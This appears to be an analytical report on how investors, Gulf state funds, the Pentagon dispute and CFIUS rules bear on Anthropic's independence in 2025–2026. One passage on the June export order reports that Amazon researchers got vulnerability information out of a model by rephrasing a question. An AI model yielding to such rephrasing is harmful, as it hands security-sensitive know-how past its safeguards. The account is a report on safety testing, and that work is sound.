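**leverage = money the investor would supply × extra cost of replacing it**

The extra cost, expressed as a percentage, might come from selling shares to someone else at a lower price, from paying more interest or from a delay.

In an invented example, a state fund plans to put $10 billion into a lab's next round. The lab could raise the money from other investors, but they would want shares worth $10.5 billion for it. The fund's leverage is therefore $500 million, the extra cost of replacing it. The lab is about to sign a $200 million contract with another state, on which it would make $60 million in profit, but the fund's government dislikes the deal. If signing would certainly drive the fund away, the lab should drop the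 contract, because it would lose more than eight times what it would earn.

The lab can rarely be certain that it would lose the fund, though. If the fund refused to invest, it would give up whatever it expected to earn on the shares, so it might well invest anyway. In this example, signing makes financial sense if the lab puts the chance of losing the fund below 12%, which is $60 million divided by $500 million.

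The answer also depends heavily on how hard the money is to replace. The cases below are invented too:

| Situation | Money affected | Extra cost | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few other investors can supply so much | $10bn | 5% | $500m |
| Others will step in at a slightly lower price | $10bn | 1% | $100m |
| Leverage just equals the profit on the contract | $10bn | 0.6% | $60m |
| The round is oversubscribed | $10bn | About 0% | Almost nothing |
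| The fund leads a $30bn round, and its exit makes every investor want better terms | $30bn | 2% | $600m |

A round is oversubscribed when investors offer more than the lab wants to take. If they offer $50 billion for a $30 billion round, the lab can lose a fund that offered $10 billion and still turn $10 billion away. The fund has almost no leverage in that round, though the lab's managers may still worry about a later year when money is scarcer.

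The formula leaves out competition between labs. Money that one lab turns down may go to a rival, which can then buy more chips. The formula also probably understates the leverage of strategic investors. Another investor's money would serve a lab just as well, but a cloud company's data centres could take years to replace, so Amazon and Google may have much more influence over Anthropic as suppliers than as shareholders.

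A large IPO reduces both numbers in the formula. Anthropic raised about $119.5 billion in November 2026, including a private sale to its suppliers, so it needs less from any one fund in the near future. It can also sell new shares on a public market, which makes each investor easier to replace. Existing investors can sell their shares there, but this takes no cash out of the company. Their sales hurt Anthropic only if they lower the price at which it can issue more stock or make its stock grants less attractive to employees.

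This relief may not last. Anthropic's computing commitments are still several times what it has raised. If its revenue grows too slowly to pay for them, it will have to ask investors for very large sums again.

### The Saudi exclusion of 2024

Anthropic's best-known refusal of Gulf money cost it very little. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought Anthropic shares for $500 million in 2021, then went bankrupt and put its 8% stake up for sale. In March 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers. One of CNBC's anonymous sources said executives had cited national security, according to The Block's *OpenAI rival Anthropic selling FTX stake but Saudi buyers left out*.

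The proceeds were going to FTX's estate and its creditors, so Anthropic gave up no cash by excluding a bidder. In the formula, the money Saudi buyers would have supplied to the lab was zero. The episode shows that Anthropic cared who owned its shares, but it doesn't show how much money Anthropic would give up to keep an owner out.

The exclusion also didn't cover every Gulf monarchy. FTX agreed to sell most of its Anthropic stake for $884 million, and the largest buyer was a company tied to Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi state fund that later helped found MGX. BTW Media's *FTX to sell majority of stake in Anthropic for US$884 million* put that company's purchase at nearly $500 million, more than half of the sale. Later coverage has tended to overlook this purchase. For example, EnterpriseAM called Qatar's sovereign fund the only known Middle Eastern backer of Anthropic before February 2026, which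 is right only for money that went to Anthropic itself.

### Amodei's memo of July 2025

Sixteen months later, Anthropic wanted Gulf money for its own use. Amodei told employees on Slack that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and he accepted that this would make dictators richer. WIRED obtained the message, and The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes from it.

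Amodei's main argument was about the amount of money: he estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought it would be substantially harder to stay at the frontier without it. Anthropic's funding round two months later raised $13 billion in total, so the source he described was several times larger than any the company had used before.

Amodei also thought Anthropic would achieve little if it alone refused Gulf investment. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports that OpenAI had launched a $500 billion data-centre project with backing from an Emirati state-owned investor. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had accompanied President Trump on his tour of the Gulf, while Anthropic was absent. Amodei wrote that nobody had managed to stop this trend collectively, and "we're now stuck with it as an individual company."

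Amodei tried to limit the investors to narrow, "purely financial" stakes that would give them no leverage over the company. According to The American Bazaar, he also told staff that Anthropic would not build data centres in the Gulf and would enforce its usage policy there. He saw selling Claude to customers in the region as a separate matter and a clear benefit, since it could improve health and help economic development.

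Amodei also set out objections to the plan. He regretted that bad people would profit from Anthropic's success, though he thought it was hard to run a business with a strict rule against it. He described a race to the bottom in which companies gain an advantage by getting ever closer to Gulf governments. He also expected to be accused of hypocrisy. In a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he had argued that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, partly so that authoritarian states cannot overpower them.

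He wrote that "the implicit promise of investing in future rounds" could give investors "some soft power", making their later requests a bit harder to resist. Kurko reports that he also worried the largest investments might be hard to get unless Anthropic agreed to other things.

This is close to the mechanism that Hirschman's and Hart's work would predict, and Amodei is the person who would have to do the adjusting. He wrote it for staff before the Gulf funds joined Anthropic's rounds, so it is more candid than a prospectus, but it is also a forecast. It shows that he recognised the danger, which might not stop him from giving in to it later but might also lead him to take more care to resist it.

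### The investments that followed

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reported that in September 2025 Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority as a "significant" investor in its $13 billion round. MGX followed with the first of its purchases in the $30 billion round of February 2026. Al-Monitor's *What Anthropic’s record $81 billion IPO means for Gulf investors* (2026) reported that Gulf investors had become major participants in the company's fundraising by the time of the IPO.

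Neither fund has disclosed how much it paid, so outsiders can't calculate its leverage. But other investors could probably have replaced most of the money. EnterpriseAM names four private investment firms that led the February round alongside MGX, and GIC's announcement of the May round lists MGX among many buyers. If we guess that MGX supplied a fifth of the February round, or $6 billion, and that replacing it would have cost Anthropic 1% more, MGX's leverage would have been $60 million, which is very little for a company of Anthropic's size.

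If the Gulf really could supply the $100 billion in Amodei's memo, and replacing it cost 5% more, the leverage would be $5 billion. Soft power depends on the money that managers hope to get from an investor, which may be far more than the investor has put in so far.

If MGX had left over a policy paper, it would also have missed much of its $20 billion unrealized profit on Anthropic. A state fund may accept such a loss for political reasons, but only serious ones. Abu Dhabi combines investment with diplomacy. Fitzgerald (2026) notes in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* that the listing came while an Emirati delegation was seeking closer ties with American companies.

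### Did Anthropic's public positions change?

If Gulf money had softened Anthropic's policy, the change should appear in the company's statements on exporting advanced chips to the Gulf, since the UAE badly wants them. Before the memo, Anthropic supported strict conditions on chip exports but not a complete ban. In March 2025 it proposed requiring countries to sign agreements with the US government before hosting certain data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. The agreements would include measures against smuggling, and high-risk countries would also have to ban their companies from working with the Chinese military, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025).

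A month later the company defended the Diffusion Rule, a regulation from the last days of the Biden administration that controlled exports of advanced chips and model weights worldwide. The rule limited how many chips could be bought by countries in its middle tier, Tier 2, which included the Gulf monarchies. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) presents such controls as essential to national security. In its formal submission, Anthropic argued that any change to the rule should make it better at keeping chips from China.

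Anthropic also suggested that Tier 2 countries with well-protected data centres could get more chips through agreements between governments. The National's *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip export debate* (2025) points out that the company named no countries. So even before the memo, Anthropic accepted that places like the UAE might buy more chips under certain conditions.

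In January 2026, after Qatar invested, Amodei published an essay with a warning that covers the Gulf fairly directly. He listed non-democratic countries with large data centres among the actors that might misuse powerful AI, because their governments could seize the machines. He ranked them well below China. He accepted that such data centres might help democracies if companies from democracies controlled them, and that they posed little risk unless they were very large. But he advised caution about building very large ones where legal protections are weak.

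MGX co-led Anthropic's next funding round a few weeks later, despite Amodei's warning. Amodei had spoken out even though MGX was a prospective investor.

Anthropic's main policy paper of the year, *2028* (May 2026), calls for tighter chip controls on China and for stopping Chinese labs from using American chips in data centres abroad. It also urges the US government to promote exports of American AI. Anthropic wrote that it worries about any powerful authoritarian system having frontier AI, but that it focuses on the Chinese Communist Party because the party is better able to use the technology for repression. The paper names no Gulf state, and none of its recommendations resembles the 50,000-chip condition of March 2025.

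Amodei returned to the subject that year in another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposes that democracies form a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to other countries. Less closely aligned countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. He doesn't name any Gulf state here either, but the plan would let Abu Dhabi join under certain conditions, much as the company's 2025 proposals would have done.

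The company's hard line on China survived, and so did Amodei's conditional approach to other authoritarian states, but its main policy paper dropped a specific set of conditions for countries that host large data centres. That could be a sign of Gulf influence, but US policy had also changed. The Trump administration rescinded the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, so the company no longer had a Tier 2 to comment on, and the administration pursued large AI deals with Gulf states. The Biden administration had also been moving in that direction, supporting Microsoft's 2024 partnership with Abu Dhabi's G42, according to *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

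The paper's strong support for exports also matched the Trump administration's programme. Anthropic was then at odds with the Pentagon and had good reason to find common ground with the administration. Pressure from the US government seems at least as likely to explain the change as a wish to please Abu Dhabi.

### Passive money or quiet dependence?

People who think the stakes are harmless have a good case. No Gulf fund is known to have a board seat or special control right at Anthropic, and other investors could probably replace the money. MGX makes money if the labs it has backed grow, and it knew Anthropic's policy positions when it invested. The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, noted in its report on MGX's purchase in May that Anthropic had defended strict chip export rules that annoyed Nvidia and Microsoft. Even Biddle, who accused Anthropic of a double standard on authoritarianism,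 thinks Abu Dhabi's stake is probably small and its influence limited.

Anthropic has also risked its investors' money over a policy before. It refused the Pentagon's terms in early 2026, shortly after MGX invested, even though its investors were divided over the dispute (Fortune, 2026). A company willing to do that may not be easily swayed by guesses about what one fund would like.

Those who worry about dependence can answer most of this. Dependence can influence a lab without any instructions from the investor, so the absence of instructions proves little. General warnings about authoritarian states are also weak evidence, since they don't harm any particular interest of Abu Dhabi's. A better test would be a decision that hurts a specific Emirati interest, such as opposing a named data centre in the UAE or selling Claude to a government that Abu Dhabi considers hostile. No such decision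 by Anthropic is publicly known.

They can also cite the memo itself. Anthropic changed its policy on which investors to accept because of the prospect of Gulf capital, before much of that capital arrived. This is evidence that the prospect of investment can influence a lab's policy. It is weaker evidence about policy toward government customers, because who has money to invest naturally affects a company's choice of investors but need not affect its choice of customers.

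The passive reading fits the record on chip exports somewhat better, mainly because of Amodei's warning in January 2026. There is hardly any evidence either way on the choice of government customers.

The IPO could help show whether Gulf investors have influenced Anthropic's position on Gulf data centres. If Anthropic had been holding back to please them, it should speak more freely now that it needs their money less, and more carefully again before its next large fundraising. If they never influenced it, its position should change with events and US policy rather than with its need for cash. A comparison with Google DeepMind would also help, because Alphabet funds it largely from its own profits. If Google is just as reluctant to criticise the UAE, Gulf shareholders are unlikely to be the main reason for Anthropic's silence, though Google has its own business in the region to protect.

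Internal records would be more convincing. Anthropic published *2028* on 14 May 2026, about two weeks before news of MGX's purchase in the Series H round. Earlier drafts of the paper would show whether someone removed a passage about the Gulf, and the comments on them might show why. Sales records could give more direct evidence about customers if they showed which governments Anthropic turned away, whether its usage policy gave Gulf agencies more freedom than similar customers elsewhere, and whether anyone mentioned an investor when making those decisions.

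## What did Anthropic's investors do when the Pentagon turned against the company?

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to cut Anthropic off from the defence industry unless it dropped two limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government carried out the threat. Several large investors privately pushed for a settlement but said little in public. Investors disagreed about whether Dario Amodei had been right to refuse, but he kept both limits.

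Much of the dispute is on the record because it went to court. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the uncontested facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling made without a trial. The investors' conduct is less certain because most accounts of it come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### The Pentagon's demand and the two refusals

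US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, roughly the use of weapons that kill without a human decision.

These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic can't see what the military asks Claude, and it can't alter or switch off a model that the military has installed. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

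In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Defence officials replied that the exceptions were unnecessary because both uses were already illegal, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*.

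If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about who could decide than about what the military should do. Government lawyers would settle what counted as surveillance under an "all lawful uses" clause, whereas Anthropic's wording would let the company claim a breach of contract.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the language. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government, to obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. Judge Lin later noted that these threats were contradictory, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger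 to national security and the second treated it as essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

### The ban and OpenAI's deal

The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

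The formal letter, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was much narrower than the post. Legally, it excluded the company from procurements for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or military command. The difference mattered a great deal to investors because a contractor could obey the letter and still use Claude for its payroll.

The Pentagon justified the designation with a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. He cited Anthropic's insistence on its terms, its "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press and an executive's question to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. He also called the company an unacceptable security threat. Yet on the morning of 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

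On 27 February, OpenAI had announced its own agreement for classified work. Sam Altman said the deal also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon already reflected those principles in law and policy. His description does not make clear whether the contract limited the Pentagon more than existing law did.

In a message to employees that later leaked, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". *Anthropic's investors are not on the same page in Pentagon fight* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that he apologised for the tone on 5 March. OpenAI opposed the designation of Anthropic, and Connie LaRossa, who works on OpenAI's national security policy, said the company was trying to have the designation removed.

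### What each investor did

Most of what is known about the investors comes from two articles published on 4 March, one by Albergotti and the other Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*.

| Investor | Reported conduct | On whose word |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the dispute with Amodei | Two people, to Reuters |
| Amazon | Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up in a meeting with Hegseth | Two people briefed on the meeting, to Albergotti |
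| Lightspeed and Iconiq (venture capital firms) | Were in contact with Anthropic's executives | Two people, to Reuters |
| Lightspeed and Iconiq | Talked to other investors about possible solutions | One person, to Reuters |
| Unnamed investors | Contacted people they knew in the Trump administration to calm the dispute | Two people, to Reuters |
| An unnamed investor | Thought that speaking up might inflame the administration | The investor, to Albergotti |
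| Another unnamed investor | Said Anthropic had asked its investors to say nothing | The investor, to Albergotti |
| Amazon and Nvidia, as members of a trade group | The group wrote a letter of concern about such designations | The letter itself |

Jassy's two conversations are compatible. Amazon sells cloud services to the Pentagon, so he had reason to avoid defending Anthropic to Hegseth even if he wanted the designation dropped. Neither article reports that he asked Amodei to give up the limits, or that Hegseth asked him to intervene. Amazon had also just announced a large investment in OpenAI, so it had less to lose than an investor that had backed only Anthropic.

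It is hard to tell why other investors stayed silent. Albergotti took their silence as a lack of support, and he may be right about some of them. But if Anthropic asked its backers to keep quiet, others may have been complying.

The letter came from the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members also include Apple and OpenAI. The group objected to using a supply-chain designation "in response to a procurement dispute" and did not name Anthropic. Companies can complain through a trade group without signing their own names, which is useful when the recipient is also a customer.

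Two weeks later, the council went further and joined three other trade associations in offering a brief supporting Anthropic to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also lists a supporting brief from socially minded investors, including the Nathan Cummings Foundation and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility. The docket doesn't show whether any of these investors owned Anthropic shares, and it doesn't list Amazon under its own name.

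Neither article of 4 March mentions MGX, GIC or Qatar's sovereign fund, although MGX and GIC had invested in Anthropic only weeks earlier.

### Investors disagreed about giving in

The people who spoke to Reuters agreed that investors had assured Anthropic of their support and asked it to find a solution. Some were annoyed that Amodei had antagonised officials instead of building relationships with them, and one person called the dispute "an ego and diplomacy problem".

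But some investors also thought it was too late to back down. If Amodei seemed to surrender, Anthropic could lose a core group of employees and the consumers who had joined because of his stand. Claude had just passed ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's App Store. So an investor who cared only about profit could have had a reason to oppose surrender, especially since AI companies compete hard for researchers.

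Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, interviewed six people who had invested in the company. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected the two limits but disliked seeing a national security matter argued in public. He also said that America's adversaries were developing the same capabilities with fewer constraints. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to be a "net positive" for the business and said Anthropic had done the right thing either way. Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital publicly praised Amodei's stand.

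Russell expected little financial damage from what he called "really just one contract", so his reservations weren't mainly about money. All four run small firms, though, and Mathews notes that the largest investors have more influence than the roughly 270 others. Some of her interviewees held their stakes through pooled vehicles, and one had recently sold. The interviews show a range of opinion, but not how much of Anthropic's capital each view represented.

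### Why a small contract could frighten large investors

The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million. Reuters put Anthropic's revenue run rate, which projects current sales over a full year, at about $19 billion in early March. Business customers supplied about 80% of revenue:

**$19 billion × 80% = $15.2 billion in enterprise sales**

**$200 million ÷ $15.2 billion = about 1.3%**

Losing 1.3% of enterprise sales for a year would cost Anthropic as much as losing the whole contract. This comparison overstates the contract's annual value, because the agreement covered two years. At $100 million a year, the break-even point is about 0.7%.

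Investors also had to think about the value of their shares. Anthropic's February funding round had valued it at $380 billion, or 20 times the March run rate. If that multiple stayed the same, each dollar of annual revenue lost would take $20 off the company's value:

| What Anthropic loses | Annual revenue | Share of enterprise sales | Effect on valuation at 20 times revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract, spread over two years | $100m | 0.7% | $2bn |
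| The full contract in one year | $200m | 1.3% | $4bn |
| One enterprise dollar in twenty | $760m | 5% | $15bn |
| The low end of "multiple billions" | $2bn | 13% | $40bn |

The last row uses an estimate Anthropic gave the court. Anthropic said the full set of government measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", including 50–100% of its sales to defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. Anthropic had an interest in giving a high figure, but the government offered no evidence against the estimate.

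Consumer goodwill could easily make up for losing the contract alone. The other 20% of revenue came to $3.8 billion, so growth of less than 3% there would replace $100 million a year, while replacing $2 billion would take more than 50%. Hable's optimism therefore made sense if the government did no more than end its own purchases, but much less sense if the government could turn Anthropic's corporate customers against the company.

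More than a hundred enterprise customers contacted Anthropic about the designation, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched from Claude to a rival model for Food and Drug Administration work that had nothing to do with defence.

### How a government can reach a lab through its investors

The Pentagon was a minor customer, but it had influence over many of Anthropic's larger ones. Threatening those customers could lower the expected value of Anthropic's shares, which gave investors a reason to call Amodei even if nobody in the government asked them to. The pressure was greater because Anthropic was arranging for employees to sell shares to investors and expected to need strong business sales for an IPO.

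Amazon, Google and Microsoft faced another risk because they were military contractors themselves. If they had taken Hegseth's post literally, they would have had to choose between that work and hosting Claude. Cloud marketplaces bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, so if two or three of these shareholders had obeyed the post, it could have hurt Anthropic more than every federal agency cancelling at once.

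Anthropic said Hegseth had no authority to ban business unrelated to defence contracts, and Judge Lin agreed. She called the measure a secondary boycott, which means punishing third parties for dealing with the real target. The legal weakness of such a threat may not matter much in the first week, when an investor's lawyers are still working out whether it applies to their client.

### Where the designation stands

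Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. A court has now ruled on each, with opposite results.

| | Designation under section 3252 of the defence code | Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
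| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Blocked on 26 March 2026 | Left in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |

In August Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that the Pentagon had denied the company due process and broken the rules for designations. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Her ruling also covers the wider ban on federal agencies using Anthropic's technology and Hegseth's boycott. The Pentagon may still choose another supplier by lawful means.

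The D.C. Circuit majority read the 2018 law more broadly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges held that a supplier can pose a risk without a bad motive. The majority thought there was enough risk because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon will need new versions. It had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the 2018 law was meant to cover deception and subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

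On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. At the start of December, one designation had been struck down, but the other still kept Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

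The courts also disagree about what provoked the government, which matters for judging the investors' complaints about diplomacy. Judge Lin thought the Pentagon would plausibly have made a quiet deal after punishing Anthropic in public. If she is right, the investors who blamed Amodei's manner were right about what provoked the government, even though he had a constitutional right to speak. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. On that view, better manners would have made little difference, and only accepting the term would have helped.

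Anthropic's sales give some idea of what the surviving designation, made under the 2018 law, costs the company. Revenue more than doubled to about $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while that designation was in force. But Judge Lin's March order blocked the boycott for nearly all of that quarter, so these figures can't show how the boycott would have affected sales.

### Amazon's part in the June export order

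In June the Commerce Department, which had played little part in the contract dispute, barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June the company announced it was taking both offline. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) describes press reports that Amazon prompted the order. Amazon's researchers had reportedly tested Fable 5 after its release and found that they could extract information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. Amazon took the finding to the White House before the order was issued.

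Amazon may have been genuinely alarmed. Some reports suggest it told Anthropic before it told the White House. The cloud analyst David Linthicum offered a less generous explanation, that Amazon sells competing models and often sees Anthropic as an enemy. Dion Hinchcliffe of the Futurum Group added that a setback for the leading lab does little harm to Amazon, which is behind in building frontier models.

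Amazon seems unlikely to have profited from deliberately sabotaging Anthropic, since Roytburg credits Anthropic with more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter. Amazon may have wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and not foreseen an export ban. Its motive remains uncertain, and the account of its role is second-hand.

Anthropic disputed the danger, saying the vulnerabilities were minor and that rival models could find them too. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised a letter in which dozens of security executives described the capability as normal for any model that can write secure code. One signatory, Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode, said the usual remedy is to tell the developer and let it patch the flaw.

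The government later lifted the order. If the reports about Amazon are accurate, the episode is the clearest case in the dispute of an investor affecting what Anthropic could sell, and Amazon didn't need its contractual rights to do it. It had technical staff who could test the model, and officials took its findings seriously. The effect was also against Amazon's interest as a shareholder, at least in the short term.

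### What Anthropic told investors before its IPO

About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, made public on 26 October, cover risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlights the political risks, including the Pentagon dispute and possible nationalisation. The company warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay purchases or decide not to buy. Nolan also singles out Amodei's reputation as a risk.

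Investors had privately raised the same concern about customers in March, although such warnings are not forecasts. People who bought shares in November could read about the concern before buying.

The listing also makes it harder to repeat the March phone calls. US rules generally stop a public company from giving selected shareholders important information that it withholds from the market, unless they agree to keep it confidential. Amodei would have to be more careful about what he tells investors like Lightspeed or Iconiq about a secret negotiation.

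### Did the investors change Anthropic's policy?

There is no sign that investors changed Anthropic's position on the two limits. The company had dropped its other restrictions during the contract talks, before the flurry of investor calls that Reuters described. Five days after that report, it sued the government, which investors hoping to calm the dispute are unlikely to have wanted.

The investors may have affected Anthropic's tone. Amodei apologised for his leaked message a day after Reuters published the complaints about his diplomacy. But he had other reasons to apologise, since the leak was embarrassing and he was still trying to reach an agreement with Michael. Those talks had begun in December, so the investors can't be credited with starting them.

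The evidence has large gaps. The anonymous accounts cover only a few days in early March, and people who want a settlement may be more willing to talk to reporters than people who are content to wait. If Anthropic softened its wording in the drafts it exchanged with Michael that week, investors could have been one reason and the designation another. Investors' support may also have helped Amodei hold out. Telling him that he would lose staff and customers if he gave in would also be a kind of investor pressure, but against settling.

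Anthropic's largest backers don't seem to have withheld money, which was their strongest form of pressure. Google and Amazon agreed to buy more stock that spring, and the May funding round valued the company at two and a half times its February valuation. Government lawyers cited the increase as evidence that Anthropic had suffered no lasting harm. Judge Lin replied that her injunction had restored normal conditions, so the spring fundraising doesn't show how long investors would have supported a lab under a full boycott.

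## How does a government respond to a supplier whose owners it distrusts?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was mainly about contract terms. A government may also object to a supplier because of who owns it. It can then block or undo the owner's investment, allow it with conditions, or bar the supplier from classified work until the owner gives up some control.

The United States has two procedures for reviewing foreign ownership. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews an investment when a foreign buyer makes it, whether or not the company sells to the government. The test for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) applies to a company that wants access to classified information, and continues to apply for as long as the company has that access. A lab with foreign shareholders and a classified contract can face both.

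### What CFIUS counts as control

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of a US business. The Treasury chairs the committee, whose members come from several departments. The committee can clear a deal, negotiate conditions or refer it to the President, who can block or unwind it.

*§ 800.208 Control*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, sets no minimum ownership percentage for control. It defines control as the power to decide important matters, "whether or not exercised". That power can come from votes, board seats, a special share, a contract or an informal arrangement among investors. Important matters include choosing new lines of business and entering or ending significant contracts. So a side letter that let a fund veto a lab's government customers could amount to control,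 even if the fund owned very few shares.

The regulation gives worked examples:

| Foreign investor's stake | Rights that come with it | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Can terminate the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% | Can veto the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13% | One of seven board seats and standard minority protections | No |
| 20% | Irrevocable promise to stay passive, with two of the standard protections | No |

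The standard protections include the right to buy more shares to avoid dilution and a veto over selling all the company's assets. They do not include a veto over new lines of business, which investors' directors sometimes get in venture deals. The committee would judge that veto case by case.

In practice, the threshold for control may be lower than the examples suggest. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb wrote in a 2020 memo, *CFIUS Shifts Focus of Critical Technology Mandatory Notifications to Export Controls*, that the committee had found control where an investor had as little as 15% and a single board seat, which is very close to the 13% example.

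CFIUS can also treat several investors as one. Five unrelated foreign investors who together own half of a company control it only if they have an arrangement, even an informal one, to act together. The committee considers whether investors belong to the same state, so it might treat MGX and Mubadala, both from Abu Dhabi, as one. It would need evidence of coordination to do the same with MGX and Qatar's fund.

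### Which smaller stakes CFIUS can review

Since February 2020 the committee has also been able to review investments that don't give the investor control, if the company is a "TID US business" (short for technology, infrastructure and data). The regulations, as republished by FindLaw, define this as a company that develops critical technologies, performs certain functions for critical infrastructure, or holds sensitive personal data on US citizens.

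According to FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*, a stake of any size in such a company becomes reviewable if it gives the foreign investor one of these:

- access to important technical information that is not public
- a board seat, an observer's seat or the right to nominate a director
- a part, beyond voting its shares, in decisions about critical technology, sensitive data or critical infrastructure

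Whether a frontier lab develops a critical technology depends largely on export controls, which can change quickly. The Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights, for example, were short-lived. The rules may instead cover a lab because of its data, since people tell chatbots about their health and finances. A lab with a large consumer service would be unwise to assume that it isn't covered.

Foreign investment faces less scrutiny when it comes through an American-managed fund. In an example from the eCFR, a foreign investor sits on such a fund's advisory board but can't control the fund, and has no board rights, technical information or say in decisions at the company the fund invests in. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can't review that indirect stake unless the investor starts receiving the company's technical information.

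### When a state-backed buyer has to file

Most CFIUS filings are voluntary, although the committee can investigate a deal that nobody reported. eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* requires filings in two main cases, one based on state ownership and the other on technology.

The state-ownership rule applies when a government has a "substantial interest" in the buyer and the buyer acquires a substantial interest in a TID business. eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* sets the first threshold at 49% of the votes and the second at 25%. For indirect stakes, the rule treats a parent company as owning all of its subsidiary. Suppose a state owns 75% of a holding company that owns 51% of the buyer. The holding company is the buyer's parent, so the state counts as owning 75% of the buyer. If the holding company had only 49% and was not the parent, the state's share would be:

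**75% × 49% = 36.75%**

That is below 49%, so the buyer would not have to file under this rule.

No sovereign investor is known to hold close to 25% of the votes in a leading American lab, so the rule aimed most directly at state-backed buyers is unlikely to apply to the Gulf and Singaporean stakes.

The technology rule can apply to much smaller holdings. It applies when the lab would need US permission to export a critical technology to the investor, and the investment gives the investor control or one of the three rights listed above. It also applies when an existing shareholder gains such rights later. The parties must file at least 30 days before the deal or change takes effect. Failing to file can bring a fine of $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is higher.

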